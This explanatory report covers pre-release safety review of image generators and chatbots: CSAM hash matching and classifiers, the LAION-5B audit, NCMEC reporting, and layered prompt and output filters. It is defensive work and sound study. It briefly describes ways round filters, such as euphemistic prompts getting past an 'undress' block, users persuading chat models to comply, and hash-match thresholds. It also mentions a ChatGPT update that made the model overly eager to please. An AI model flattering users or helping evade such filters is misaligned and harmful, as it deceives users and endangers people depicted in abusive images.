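# Safety review and human sign-off before the release of generative AI models, and what happens without them

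## What is reviewed before a generative model is released

Generative AI models are programs that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many can also edit a photograph that the user uploads, for example by swapping the background, changing the clothes or putting the same person into another scene. A chatbot converses in text using a large language model, a system that is trained on an enormous body of writing and gives plausible, though not always accurate, answers on almost any topic. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok now make and edit pictures too, so the two kinds of tool have largely merged. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone.

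Pre-release review means all the checks a developer makes before a model, a feature or a change reaches users. Reviewers look for many kinds of harm, from instructions for violence to political fakes, but two come up repeatedly with image tools. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, whether photographed, edited or generated. In the UK, possessing or making it is a crime however it was produced, even if the child never existed, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent, and the victim may never have posed for an intimate photo.

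### The model and the product around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, used to turn an input into an output. Most users reach it through a product, which adds accounts, buttons, usage limits and filters. A chatbot also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives it before any user message.

Safeguards, which prevent or limit harmful output, can be built into the model or the system around it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists improvements to the image model and protections in the surrounding system. The latter include ChatGPT's refusals to write prompts for some images, and classifiers, which are models that score how likely a prompt or picture is to break a rule.

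The division matters because the same model can be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of the complete system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. When the sexual prompts were run with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models, the filters blocked 89.1% of attempts, 10.4% returned a harmless picture, and 0.52% would have given the user a forbidden image. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they suggest that a product using this model without the filters would be much less safe.

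### The order of the checks

Companies vary in the details, but the accounts that OpenAI and Google have published follow roughly the same sequence.

Researchers and data engineers start by reviewing the training data. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first removed violent and sexual images so that the model would not learn to make them. The classifier used for this erred heavily towards deletion, because developers can add data later far more easily than they can make a model unlearn it. The filtering removed about 5% of the training set, including many harmless pictures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. To find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the child-safety organisation Thorn recommends comparing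 the data with digital fingerprints of known illegal files, or using classifiers and manual checks.

The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on sample answers written by people or existing models. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score reflects safety as well as correctness, helpfulness and whether users like the answer. The model's tendency to refuse therefore competes with other tendencies, which is a good reason to put filters around the model as well.

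Several groups then test the model. As of 2025, OpenAI used automated question sets to measure ability and usefulness, and experienced staff spent time using each new model in sessions they called "vibe checks". A separate set of safety tests, mostly about what a malicious user could extract, could block a launch. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, the company added red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a published account of one image model, describes tests throughout training, red teaming by specialist teams, and an independent assessment by evaluators from outside the development team.

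Developers in the UK could not lawfully test whether a model would produce CSAM, because making CSAM is a crime. AISI notes that most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead. In November 2025, the government introduced measures that would let it authorise a small number of organisations to test models for this directly, under strict conditions.

Product and safety engineers build the filters, which can screen the request before it reaches the image model, any picture the user uploads, and the finished picture before anyone sees it. Ideally, the testers then attack the complete system, since a fault may lie in how two parts interact even if each passed on its own.

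The next step is sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person or committee that a release may go ahead. Outsiders see less of this step than of any other. Google reports that "Ethics & Safety Reviews" took place before its model's release. OpenAI describes weighing good test results against the unease of some expert testers before it launched a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Neither company names the people who decided.

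The developer then releases the model in stages, first to a small group and then more widely, depending on what it observes. After running its safety checks, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with reactions to the old model before deciding whether to launch. A few members of the public therefore use the model before anyone has approved the launch, so safety tests completed by the day of the announcement may already be too late for them.

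### Review before release and moderation after it

Once the product is live, the developer moderates its use. Automated systems and staff look for misuse, block or remove individual pieces of content, and suspend individual accounts. Pre-release review assesses the system as a whole, using results from a sample of tests. Filters are part of both, since engineers build and test them before launch and they then run on live requests.

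In the early days, human moderators could review nearly every suspicious image. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the first users had made over 3 million images, that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. That is at most 1,500 flagged images and perhaps 450 violations. At 4 billion images a week, the same rate would give reviewers up to 2 million images to check each week. The comparison is crude, because people do not download or share everything they make, but it shows why a company at today's scale cannot plan to release a model first and have people deal with violations afterwards.

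Moderation also works only if the developer can see what users do. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone can run it on a private computer, where nobody can suspend an account and the user can leave the filters off. AISI expects offenders to keep misusing these models in particular, and argues that checks on the base model before release cannot fully prevent it. But the original developer of an open-weight model controls little beyond the work it does before release.

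### Three jobs that go by the name of human review

A company can truthfully say that it has human review while doing only one of three quite different jobs.

In one kind of human review, a person looks at pictures or answers and says whether they break a rule. Red teamers do this before launch, and moderators do it afterwards. People also judge outputs purely for quality. Google had raters compare pictures side by side, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 1,073 on overall preference, against 942 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This is also human evaluation, but it doesn't test whether the model will edit a stranger's photo to remove their clothes.

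Many software teams require a second engineer to read a change to the code or to a system prompt before it goes live for users. The second engineer is looking for mistakes. Someone reading the code for a new button will probably notice if the button crashes the app, but has no particular reason to consider what a hostile user might do with it.

An official or a committee reads the test results, the red team's findings and any legal or privacy analysis, then decides whether to approve the release. The official may never look at a generated picture, and so relies entirely on other people having looked at the right ones.

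None of these jobs can replace another. A platform may employ a thousand moderators but have nobody with the authority to stop a launch. A committee may carefully review and approve a product, and a month later one engineer may, with little scrutiny, approve a change that undoes the conditions the committee relied on.

### What counts as a release

A new model is the obvious case. But a good many changes alter the risk and leave the model exactly as it was.

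One thing to review before release is a new place to use the model. People can use Grok through a chatbot inside the social network X, through a separate app and website, or by summoning the @Grok account into a conversation on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, treats these as three distinct offerings. With the first two, other people can see a picture only if the user shares a link, but a picture that @Grok posts in a public thread is public immediately.

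xAI had written a privacy impact assessment for Grok in general (a written analysis of how a product could harm people's privacy and how the company will prevent it), but none for @Grok specifically. It told the Commissioner that none was necessary, because the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. The Commissioner agreed that @Grok involved no new data processing and still thought that it needed its own assessment, since its pictures go to everyone who can see the thread. The Commissioner has the better of this argument. xAI was describing what happens to the data, and the change was in who sees the result, which for a victim of NCII is a large part of the injury.

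A new button can also warrant review, even if it only makes an existing capability easier to use. In late December 2025, X put an "Edit Image" button on pictures across the platform, including other people's. Users had been able to edit images with Grok for months, but the button reduced the effort involved and gave them the option to alter a stranger's photograph as they looked at it. Sexualised images of real people spread within days.

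Changes to a system prompt are easy to overlook because they are only a few lines of text, but they take effect quickly. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT too eager to please, staff rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb the worst of it, whereas restoring the old model took around 24 hours. A prompt change can presumably make a chatbot's behaviour worse just as quickly. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

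Matching the size of the review to the effect of the change is more practical than running every check for every altered line. A company that checked everything would ship almost nothing, and its reviewers would soon stop reading. A change deserves fresh testing and sign-off if it brings in photographs of new people, a wider audience or a new ability, or if it removes an obstacle that used to slow abusers down. A new button colour needs only a quick look from a colleague. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) fits this pattern because it covers both the model and a "thinking mode", which lets the image system search the web and make several pictures from one prompt.

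### One feature, from proposal to launch

Imagine a photo-sharing app whose owner wants to add Restyle, a tool that changes the clothes in a user's own pictures.

The product manager first writes a proposal specifying who may use Restyle, on whose photographs, and where the results will appear. The privacy team uses it to write the privacy impact assessment, in which they identify the main danger, that people will upload pictures of somebody else and ask for versions with less clothing.

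The company wants to train its existing image model further on fashion photographs. Data engineers screen the new pictures and record what they removed and how. Researchers add examples of requests the model should decline, and the result is a numbered model version with a log of what changed.

Testers of an image-editing tool write two sets of prompts, ordinary ones ("make my jacket red") and abusive ones, and report the failure rate for each. They include ordinary prompts because refusing to recolour a jacket is also a failure. A red teamer then finds, for example, that the tool correctly rejects the word "undress" but responds to "ready for the beach" by putting a clothed stranger into a bikini. The team records this in the tracking system as a fault that blocks the launch.

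An engineer tightens the filter on generated images. A colleague reviews the change and approves it, leaving a record in the code history. The testers then rerun both test sets on the whole product and issue a second report.

The file goes to the head of safety, who has the authority to refuse the release. The signed, dated decision allows Restyle to go to 1% of adult users for two weeks, only on pictures from their own accounts and with no automatic public posting. It requires the team to switch Restyle off if the number of confirmed non-consensual intimate images passes a stated limit. After two weeks, somebody compares the results with that limit and records a decision to widen, hold or withdraw the release. The company publishes an account of its tests and the remaining weaknesses. Moderators receive a queue of flagged pictures and written rules for handling them, and the engineers on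 call receive instructions for turning Restyle off.

Two months later, another team proposes putting the Restyle button under everybody's photographs because usage is disappointing. The model and filters would stay the same, but the privacy assessment, tests and approval covered only people editing their own pictures, so the file has to go back to the head of safety.

### From a waiting list to routine system cards

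Public documentation of these steps is fairly recent. With GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI let selected companies use the model commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. One of its policy researchers, Sandhini Agarwal, told a reporter in 2021 that "maybe that should change for future models", according to an article that the AI Incident Database reposted. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 more slowly. It gave access to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022, asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces, and in May began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. By July, it was inviting a million people, according to its post *DALL·E now available in beta*. In October 2023 OpenAI issued a system card with DALL·E 3. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and Google calls its equivalents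 model cards. In 2024 eleven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, publicly committed to child-safety principles that Thorn had drawn up with the group All Tech Is Human. By late 2026 system and model cards had become routine. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists dozens, many dated only weeks apart, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* includes addenda for updates to existing models. One of the latest on OpenAI's list covers a safeguard instead of a product, a classifier that detects CSAM in images. A card is still the developer's account of its own work, and a company can publish one without revealing who approved the release or what they were worried about.

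## Detecting child sexual abuse material

Developers look for CSAM in training data, photographs that users upload and images that models produce. They cannot collect examples for staff to study, as they would with gore. Viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, and most research institutions have no exemption, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) explains. Detection therefore starts with a few organisations that may lawfully handle the material. They convert confirmed images into digital fingerprints, called hashes, and give these to companies, which can then search their own files without anyone opening a picture.

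### Matching files against known images

A hash is a short string of digits that a formula produces from a file. In hash matching, a child-protection organisation runs the formula on each confirmed image and compiles a list of the hashes. A company then runs the same formula on its own files and checks the results against the list.

Exact hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, match two files only if they are identical bit for bit. False alarms are very rare, but saving a picture in another format or adding a watermark produces an unrelated hash. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a trial of Facebook's hashing tools, points out that abuse images typically pick up small changes like these as people share them.

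Perceptual hashes depend on how a picture looks. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified version that divides the picture into blocks and writes a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether the block is brighter or darker than average. Shrinking the picture or adding a small logo changes few of these digits.

PDQ, from Facebook's owner Meta, is a working example, and the software library pkg.go.dev lists its steps. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, turns it grey and smooths it down to 64 by 64. It then uses a mathematical transform to break the result into waves and keeps the 256 broadest, which capture large shapes, not fine detail. The hash is a string of 256 digits, one for each wave, set by whether that wave is stronger or weaker than the median.

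To compare two pictures, the computer counts the places where their hashes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Hashes of unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 places, as two runs of 256 coin tosses would. PDQ's documentation recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match. A higher threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also produces more false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes an experiment in which a threshold of 32.5%, or about 83 places, produced false matches for 1% of ordinary images.

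The most widely used perceptual hash for CSAM is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. It also divides the picture into parts, measures them and compares the results by distance. The finer details are secret, as is the main American database of hashes, because offenders could use either to evade detection. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) notes that this secrecy also prevents independent audits, so outsiders have to take PhotoDNA's accuracy largely on trust.

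That American database belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that serves as the national clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Its analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list that companies receive. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In 2024, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had 2.2 million hashes and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had 14 million, according to LAION (2024), a non-profit that used both lists to clean a training set. Companies use NCMEC's list voluntarily. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send NCMEC reports, so the 78 are a small minority, though others may get hash matching through a supplier such as Thorn.

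### Why a new image has no match

Hypha's *Similarity at scale* classes PhotoDNA and PDQ as "syntactic" methods because they compare patterns of light and dark. It uses "semantic" only for machine learning that deals with what a picture depicts. A PDQ hash does not indicate whether a picture shows a child. A match means only that somebody has already examined a very similar picture and found it illegal.

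A newly generated image has no such predecessor, even if its content would be obvious to a person. If an offender slightly crops a known abuse image or lowers its resolution, the copy will probably still fall within the threshold. But when a teenager uploads a classmate's school photograph and has the clothes removed, the result resembles only the school photograph, which is on no list because it was innocent.

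Hash matching is still useful in an image generator for checking uploads. Some offenders give the model existing CSAM to alter, and a hash check can block any file that is already on a list. Once analysts have confirmed a generated image and added its hash, other services can detect copies of it too. However, hash matching cannot detect CSAM in a generator's output when it is first produced, because each image is new and not yet on a list.

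### Classifiers for unseen images

Companies use classifiers to detect CSAM in new images. One type learns from confirmed CSAM and harmless images, then estimates the probability that a new image is CSAM. Thorn offers a classifier that scores images this way. Only an organisation that has lawful access to the material, or a partner with such access, can train or properly test one. This makes it hard for outsiders to check a supplier's published error rates, because repeating the test would require a collection that is illegal for them to hold.

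The other design combines two models that engineers can train on legal pictures. One estimates the age of each person and the other scores the sexual content, and the system flags an image if both results pass their thresholds. It should not flag a family beach photograph, which isn't sexual, or adult pornography, which shows no children. But the pair misses more than either model would alone, because both have to be right. If each model catches 95% of what it should and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches only about 90%.

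On a service that permits adult sexual content, this second design depends almost entirely on how accurately it estimates age, because the other test excludes very little. Age is also harder to judge. When the Canadian centre's analysts checked suspected images for a Stanford audit in 2023, they could record a person's age as visually ambiguous. Age is even harder to judge in generated images, because an invented person has no real age to look up.

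### How small error rates add up

Recall is the share of violating images that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. Suppose a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% screens 4.6 million images, of which 23,000 (0.5%) break the rules. The error rates are invented, but the volumes are estimates for 11 days of Grok's output, reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

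The filter catches 21,850 of the violating images and misses 1,150. It also flags 45,770 of the 4,577,000 harmless ones, or 1%. Moderators therefore receive 67,620 flags, about a third of them correct. Checking them at a minute each would take about 102 hours a day for 11 days, or 13 people working eight hours a day without breaks.

Raising the recall would hardly change the workload, since even perfect recall would add only 1,150 flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to 40 hours a day, and more than four in five flags would be correct. The rarity of violations matters just as much. If only 46 of the 4.6 million images broke the rules, the original filter would still raise about 46,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct. A company that advertises a filter as "99% accurate" has therefore said very little about how often its flags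 are correct.

How much a false positive matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If the filter only blocks a harmless picture, the user can try again, and no moderator needs to be involved. But a person should look at the picture before the company reports the user for a child abuse offence.

### The LAION-5B audit

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the best-known search of a training set. The search examined LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. The dataset was a list of about 5.85 billion web links with captions and a score for how likely each picture was to be "not safe for work". It did not include the pictures themselves, which anyone training a model downloaded separately.

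David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the method to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The team started with the links that the dataset's own scores rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the pictures. It sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts could legally view them and remove errors. LAION had a mathematical summary of each picture's content, so the team then looked for entries whose summaries were closest to those of the confirmed images. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA to check.

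The team ran pictures that did not match anything known through Thorn's classifier and sent those with the highest scores to Canada as well. It also compared the exact hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC. This method is crude, but it still found a number of known images because the dataset was so large.

The search turned up 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008. Thiel considered this an undercount. Hash lists are incomplete, about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and the search might have missed images with misleadingly low "unsafe" scores. Thiel guessed that the real figure was two to five times what the team had found.

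LAION had tried to filter the dataset before publishing it, using a machine-learning model to compare pictures with a list of unwanted keywords. Some were poorly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal concept that such a model has had little chance to learn. Thiel argued that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove all the known CSAM while it was assembling the dataset. In August 2022 a user flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, where people downloaded the dataset, and 404 Media found that nobody dealt with it for seven months.

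LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the old dataset with its partners' hashes. If it had removed only those links, anyone could have found abuse images by comparing the two versions. To obscure them, LAION also deleted about 65 million entries that had high "unsafe" scores and suspicious words in their text.

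Those deletions also show how much a general filter for sexual content can help. Most of the known CSAM had an unsafe score above 0.99, although Thiel supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95. The score helped narrow the search but was a very poor guide to which pictures were illegal, since there were around 29,000 deletions for every known link.

LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound. That is fair for working links to files its partners already knew about, since many of the links were probably dead, but it cannot be an upper bound for all the CSAM in the original dataset. LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies, and the hash lists don't include images that nobody has reported. LAION found only 18 matches using the IWF's 2.2 million hashes.

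Cleaning the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that there were thousands of versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, some of which users had trained further to make explicit pictures. Removing CSAM also does not ensure that a new model cannot produce it, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two. Thiel thought that real abuse images probably influenced the output as well, particularly when many copies of one victim's picture were present, but the audit did not measure by how much. Thiel therefore suggested more drastic changes to datasets of this kind, such as leaving out explicit material or images of children altogether.

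### Screening training data now

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* advised developers to check future datasets against lists of known CSAM. Amazon does so. In 2025, it scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 possible matches before training and reported all of them to NCMEC. Its staff reviewed the matches only after the company had reported them. Amazon (2026) told the Senate in an April letter that 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.6% were false positives.

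Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. If "billions" means at least two billion, Amazon wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of the harmless items. That rate is far lower than the 1% in the worked example, but only one flag in 250 was correct because CSAM was so rare in the data.

This was a sensible way to clean training data. Removing a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions is a trivial loss, and OpenAI made much the same choice with DALL·E 2. Amazon's mistake was to send the same flags to NCMEC without checking them. It has since retracted the false reports, and now has people confirm a match from the public web before reporting it.

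Other companies also search their training data, and in 2025 they sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports of CSAM found there. Amazon reported far more than any other company. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" and asked where the data had come from.

Amazon carries out these scans under Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which it and other developers voluntarily committed to in 2024. The principles cover the development, deployment and maintenance of a model. In its progress report, Amazon says it tests its models, blocks exploitative prompts and responses, and gives customers a channel to report suspected CSAM. It also puts an invisible watermark on every picture from its own image models and by default attaches a record of the picture's origin,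 which can help police tell a generated child from a real victim.

Amazon also says it is not aware of any case in which its models have generated CSAM. This is weaker evidence than the scanning figures because it depends on how hard Amazon has looked, and the law limits how directly a developer can test whether a model will produce such material. The scanning figures are more convincing partly because they are embarrassing to Amazon. The company gave them in a letter replying to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had opened an inquiry into eight technology companies two weeks earlier.

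### From a detected file to an investigator

A US company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The law does not require the company to search for the material or to include useful detail in the report, as Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*.

NCMEC's computers first compare any attached files with those its staff have already labelled, so analysts don't have to view the same images again. Just over half the images that companies sent in 2025 were duplicates. Analysts label new files with the type of content and the child's estimated age, and try to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC refers a report to the appropriate police force if it includes enough information, which usually means user details, the image and a possible location. It marks a report "informational" if it has too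 little information or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. More than 4.5 million reports received that label in 2025.

Details about an image can help investigators identify a child within hours. In February 2026, NCMEC received images of the abuse of an infant boy that appeared to be new. Data embedded in the files pointed to a possible home in Louisiana, and investigators identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of NCMEC's referral.

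Reports connected with generative AI often lack such a lead. Their number rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The 2025 figure is almost useless as a measure of how much CSAM people are generating, as the breakdown shows.

| Subject of the AI-related reports in 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data (nearly all false positives, since retracted) | 1.1 million |
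| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies identified in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
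| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

The reporting form is part of the problem because it has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". In January 2026, Pfefferkorn complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for a generated picture, a text prompt asking for one, or an old photograph in a training set. For six months, newspapers and politicians had taken 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as proof of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon. None of Amazon's reports concerned a generated image, and they included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form, but that companies would still choose what to put in it.

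The reports also leave out generated images that companies fail to recognise. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000. Counts by specialists are a better guide to the trend because they are based on the images themselves rather than on boxes that companies tick. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, though some of that rise could come from more searching.

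The main defect in xAI's reports was missing information about users. Oregon's November 2026 complaint against Grok's operators, which Silverman describes, says the company sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, of which fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable. This matches what NCMEC told Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* says police could not initially act on more than 90% of the reports.

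xAI later resubmitted the reports, but it and NCMEC differ on how readily it did so. Fernández (2026), writing to Grassley for xAI, said the company met NCMEC promptly after NCMEC raised the problem in late 2025, and by 10 January 2026 had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. NCMEC says it met xAI's staff at their headquarters but still had to take the matter to X Corp., the company behind X, before xAI resubmitted anything.

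They agree that the reports improved. By August 2026 xAI was including names, email and IP addresses and, where relevant, the prompt behind an image, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. A generated picture has no camera data or real location to trace, so the account and the prompt may be investigators' only leads.

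## How image generators and chatbots filter prompts and outputs

A commercial image generator has to screen for much more than CSAM, because its operator usually also forbids gore, extremist propaganda, some political fakes and humiliating pictures of real people. A newly made picture of any of these won't match any list of known images, so the operator places filters at several points between the user's request and the finished picture. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the phrase "defense in depth" for the company's safeguards as a whole, meaning that an attempt that gets past one should run into another.

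### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI counts "compromising depictions of real people" among the things its image tools should prevent. An example would be an image of a colleague lying drunk on the floor at the office party, made from a photograph of her that a user uploaded to ChatGPT.

The chat model handles the request first. It has the most context because its input includes the earlier conversation, which may contain complaints about this colleague. It can refuse, ask what the picture is for, or suggest something kinder. But its developer has also trained it to be helpful, and a persistent user can sometimes persuade it to comply.

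If the chat model passes the request on, a separate check screens the prompt before the image model runs. This check only screens prompts and doesn't have to keep up a conversation, so flattery and invented excuses should affect it less. In this case, the text alone is weak evidence of misuse, because without the photograph, a drunk woman at an office party could be a scene from a comedy.

The photograph, of a woman smiling at a desk, is just as harmless by itself. A check on uploads can detect nudity, compare the file with known abuse images or estimate whether the person is a child, and this picture would pass all three. The harm comes from combining the photograph with the prompt. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts, aimed at malicious edits. Its April card for Images 2.0 describes checks on both kinds of input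 but doesn't list a combined analysis.

The image model then draws the picture, and an output check examines it before the user sees it. This check can catch things that earlier layers cannot, such as nudity that the prompt never mentioned or a slogan on a wall in the picture. But unless it also receives the original photograph, it cannot distinguish a real colleague from an invented woman.

OpenAI uses one "safety reasoning model" to check both the inputs and outputs of its image generator. OpenAI trained the model, which handles text and images, to reason about the company's content policies. Using the same model for both checks presumably makes it easier to apply a new rule to both at once, though a gap in its training could also weaken both.

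Action against accounts comes last and covers the longest period. The other layers apply to a single request or conversation, but an account review may show that the same person has tried forty variations on the same woman's photograph. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to check past conversations for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, also describes interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

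Suspending an account does not remove pictures the user has already saved. OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in its images. If a victim finds an image before the company does, the watermark can help OpenAI establish whether the picture came from its tools.

### How the system grew

DALL·E 3, released in 2023, generated images from text prompts. Its safeguards did not have to cover uploaded photographs, and OpenAI could handle requests for images of real people largely by having the system decline those that named a public figure.

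That approach was no longer enough once users could upload photographs of people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator, built into the chat model, that could transform photographs as well as make realistic pictures from scratch. OpenAI also relaxed its rule on public figures. It allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let them opt out. The filters then had to detect whether a picture could harm the person it showed, which is much harder than checking a prompt for a famous name.

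A generated video can be harmful because of its sound as well as its images. OpenAI ran safety models on prompts, video frames, audio transcripts, written scene descriptions and users' comments for Sora 2, its 2025 video generator, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. A check on frames alone would pass a clip of a politician at a lectern, whatever the politician appeared to say. At launch, OpenAI also refused all video uploads and any photograph that showed a realistic person, and set stricter moderation thresholds for material involving minors.

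The more frames a filter checks, the more likely it is to block a harmless video by mistake. Suppose it checks one frame per second of a 20-second clip, wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, and blocks any clip with a flagged frame. If its errors were independent, it would block 18% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but an operator still can't assume that a threshold that works for still pictures will work for video.

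### The arithmetic of layers

Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss only 0.1%, if getting past one filter didn't make a request any more likely to get past the next. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, 100 would pass the first filter, 10 of those would pass the second, and 1 would pass the third.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests are of a kind that no layer recognises, perhaps because they use a symbol missing from all the training data. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, all 50 of this kind get through, plus about 1 of the other 950. The system now lets through 5.1%, roughly fifty times as many as before. A fourth filter of the same sort would probably stop that 1 request, but it wouldn't stop any of the 50.

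The number of filters matters less than whether they fail on the same requests. A prompt filter and an output filter work from different information, so one may catch what the other misses. But a company usually trains all its filters to enforce one policy, and anything the policy's writers did not think of may get past all of them.

Using several filters also increases false alarms. If each of three filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9%.

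### How often the filters work

OpenAI published enough detail about Images 2.0 to compare this arithmetic with a real system. It wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, generated the pictures and measured which filters would have caught those that broke its rules. An AI model identified the violations, using the consensus of ten judgements for each picture. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and the "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing.

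| Images 2.0, adversarial prompts | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If the two checks had failed independently in standard mode, about 20 forbidden pictures would have passed both. In fact, 27 did, so the checks share some weaknesses, but not many. In thinking mode, 58 passed both, compared with the 56 expected if the checks had failed independently.

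This is encouraging, but the test could count only violations that the grader recognised. If the grader and the filters all miss some kind of harmful picture, the results list it as safe. A test like this is least able to measure the 5% in the example above.

The filters scored lower in thinking mode (87.5%) than without it (96.1%), but almost the same share of forbidden pictures got through. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture where it could, so far fewer bad images reached the filters. Those that did were presumably subtler and harder to catch. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that thinking mode was more dangerous.

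OpenAI's September test compared Images 2.0 with the two models in Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. A forbidden picture would have reached the user in 1.64% of attempts with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst. None of the differences was statistically significant. Images 2.0 also did worse in September than in April, when the figure was below 1% in both modes, most likely because the prompts or the grading had changed. Results from different cards therefore don't reliably show whether a company's filters are improving.

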